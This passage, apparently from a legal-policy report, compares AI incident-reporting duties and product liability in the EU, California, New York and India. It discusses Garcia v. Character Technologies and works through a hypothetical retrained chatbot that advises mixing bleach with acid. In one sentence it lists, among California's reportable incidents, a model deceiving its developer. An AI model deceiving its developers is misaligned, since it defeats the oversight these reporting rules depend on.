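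California's SB 53 requires only the developer to report, and only a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that certain kinds of incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The second is injury caused by a loss of control of the model, and the third is injury caused by theft of its weights or tampering with them. The fourth is the model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also send reports to the state.

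| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer that has signed, for a model with systemic risk | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
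| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The Code's deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, and California's start when the developer discovers the incident. If the partner doesn't tell the developer about a fault, a developer without access to the conversations may never learn of it, and the deadlines may never start. A contract that requires the partner to report serious faults within 24 hours would therefore also help the developer meet its legal duties.

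### Who pays for harm in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states had to write it into national law by that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that companies supply free of charge as part of their business. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless.

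The partner is liable as the manufacturer of the finished chatbot. The developer can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component, if a defect in the model made the chatbot defective. When both are liable, the user can claim the full amount from either, and the companies then divide the cost between themselves. A contract can affect that division but can't limit what they owe the user. For example, Anthropic's $1,000 limit for previews would not cap an injured user's claim under the directive.

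A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, becomes liable as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part its changes did not affect. A modification can count as within the original manufacturer's control if that manufacturer authorised it, so a developer that licenses a model for retraining may find it harder to argue that the retraining was outside its control.

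The directive also helps users prove their claims when they can't examine how the product works. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, such as conversation logs or test results, and presumes a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the user's claim is probably right.

But the directive covers only some kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that the user doesn't use for work. If a chatbot frightens or insults a user, they usually can't claim unless a doctor would recognise the effect as an illness. Claims for other losses depend on national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make some of these claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

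It is also unclear how the directive applies to bad advice. Under its recitals, information is not a product, which would protect the publisher of an e-book with a dangerous recipe. But a chatbot is software, and if it generates the same recipe, the software has arguably failed. The courts will have to decide whether to treat the chatbot's recipe as information or as a software failure.

### The claim against Google in Garcia v. Character Technologies

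The United States has no equivalent federal law on software. Courts mostly apply each state's rules on negligence and defective products. The penalties in California's SB 53, up to $1 million per violation for large developers, go to the state rather than to injured users. The federal framework ordered in June 2026 is voluntary and covers access before release.

Garcia v. Character Technologies is the best-known attempt to hold the supplier of a model liable for another company's chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had become deeply attached to chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. The founders had developed language models at Google before leaving to start the company, and Google rehired them in 2024 under a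 deal that also gave it a licence to the company's technology.

Garcia argued, among other things, that Google was liable as a component manufacturer. A component manufacturer can be liable if the component was defective, or if the manufacturer took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. Google answered that it was a separate company and had not designed or managed the app.

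In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the claim against Google proceed. She also treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a claim. The ruling therefore didn't establish that Google had supplied a model, or that the model was defective.

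The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, so no jury decided whether Google was liable. No appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning, and other courts are free to reject it. The case leaves open whether an ordinary licence is enough to make a developer liable, since Google's alleged ties to Character Technologies went much further. It also does not show how a court would divide responsibility if the partner had retrained the model.

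Under the rule about substantial participation, a developer that helps its partner test the finished chatbot may face more risk of liability than one that only sends the weights, because it takes more part in integrating the model. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to stay out of the tests where its knowledge would help most. Courts could reduce this problem by giving weight to what the developer knew and disclosed.

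### A public test in India today

India has no general AI law that defines a release or requires approval for a test like Microsoft's, and its 2024 advisory on under-tested models was not binding. In November 2025 the government published guidelines that favoured relying on existing laws for now. So a company could probably still run an unannounced chatbot test there, as long as it followed general data, security and consumer protection rules.

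The strictest reporting deadline is for security incidents. CERT-In, the national computer security agency, requires companies to report certain cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours of noticing them. A chatbot that turns abusive without being attacked doesn't clearly fall under this rule.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires companies to tell people how their data will be used and, in most cases, to get their consent. But the rules published in November 2025 gave companies 18 months to prepare for the main duties. On that timetable, a test in early 2027 would still fall under older, narrower rules.

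Users may also struggle to get compensation. The Consumer Protection Act of 2019 allows claims for harm from defective products and poor services, but its definition of a service excludes anything provided free of charge. A paying ChatGPT Go subscriber is therefore in a much better position to claim than someone using a free test chatbot. The Act's product liability rules cover emotional distress only when it accompanies an injury, an illness or damage to property, so Gupta would probably have had no claim under them.

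### One test under EU and Californian law

Suppose a developer in California licenses the model with 100 billion parameters to a retailer of cleaning products in January 2027 and gives the retailer a copy of the weights. The retailer retrains the model on 15,000 old customer-service exchanges, as the licence allows. In February it offers the resulting chatbot free to 20,000 people in Ireland and labels the release a test.

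The chatbot tells some users to mix bleach with an acidic descaler, which releases chlorine gas. Two of them go to hospital with lung injuries. A third user ignores the advice, but the chatbot insults her and she sleeps badly for a week. The companies then replay the conversations. The original model warns against the mixture in all 300 replays, while the retrained one recommends it in 12 of 300.

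The second column of answers assumes that the retailer ran the same test in California instead:

| Question | Test in Ireland | Test in California |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a release? | Yes, almost certainly | Yes, probably |
| Must anyone report the injuries? | Uncertain | Probably not under SB 53 |
| Must the retailer pay the injured users? | Very likely | Likely, but on uncertain grounds |
| Must the developer pay them? | Uncertain | Uncertain |
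| Can the third user claim? | Not under the directive | Probably not |

The developer places the model on the EU market when it supplies the weights to the retailer for use in Ireland, and the retailer places the chatbot on the market when it offers the chatbot to the public there. This is true whatever the price, and even if the release is called a test. The retailer doesn't become the model's provider, because its retraining used only about one three-millionth of the compute threshold for becoming one.

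The developer remains the provider of the original model, which is large enough for the Act to presume systemic risk. Two serious lung injuries count as a serious incident under Article 55 if the model led to them, even indirectly. A developer that signed the Code would have 15 days to report after learning that its model was involved. It could object that the retailer's altered copy is no longer its model, and the guidelines are unclear on this. Reporting anyway would be wise, since the same weakness might appear when other partners retrain the model.

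The AI Act doesn't require the retailer to report the injuries, because a cleaning assistant is probably not high-risk. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which the AI Act's recitals describe as a safety net, might require a report. It requires manufacturers to report accidents in which a consumer product seriously harms someone's health, but whether a chatbot on its own counts as a product is unsettled.

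The two injured users have a strong claim against the retailer under the Product Liability Directive, unless the court treats the advice as mere information. The developer will cite the 300 clean replays to argue that the retraining caused the defect. The users could answer that 300 replays don't rule out a rare failure in the original model. They could also argue that the developer authorised the retraining, and that a model which loses basic safety warnings after training on ordinary customer messages was badly designed from the start. The second argument seems reasonable if the developer knew of this weakness and didn't warn the retailer, but no EU court has yet had a chance to apply the new rules to such a case.

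In California, licensing the model to the retailer is a deployment, so the developer must publish its transparency report by the handover. The developer seems to have only a weak argument that the four-week test was an evaluation, because the retailer was mainly trying out its own product rather than evaluating the frontier model.

The number of people injured is far below the threshold of more than 50. The users could call the chatbot's behaviour a "loss of control" that caused bodily injury, but SB 53 doesn't define that phrase, and one piece of bad advice probably doesn't fit. SB 53 therefore probably doesn't require the developer or the retailer to report anything.

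The injured users could sue both companies for negligence. A retailer of cleaning products should know about chlorine gas, and it could easily have tested for this advice before the launch. A claim for a defective product is less certain. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people became severely ill after using a mushroom encyclopedia to identify mushrooms they had picked. A federal appeals court applying California law held that the book's ideas were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The retailer could compare its chatbot to the book, but the publisher had only printed what an author wrote, whereas the retailer trained the software that produced the advice.

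Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, companies that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that something else caused the harm or that another company was at fault, so the developer would probably rely on the replays here too. If the developer's engineers had helped with the retraining, the users could answer that the developer played a substantial part in building the chatbot.
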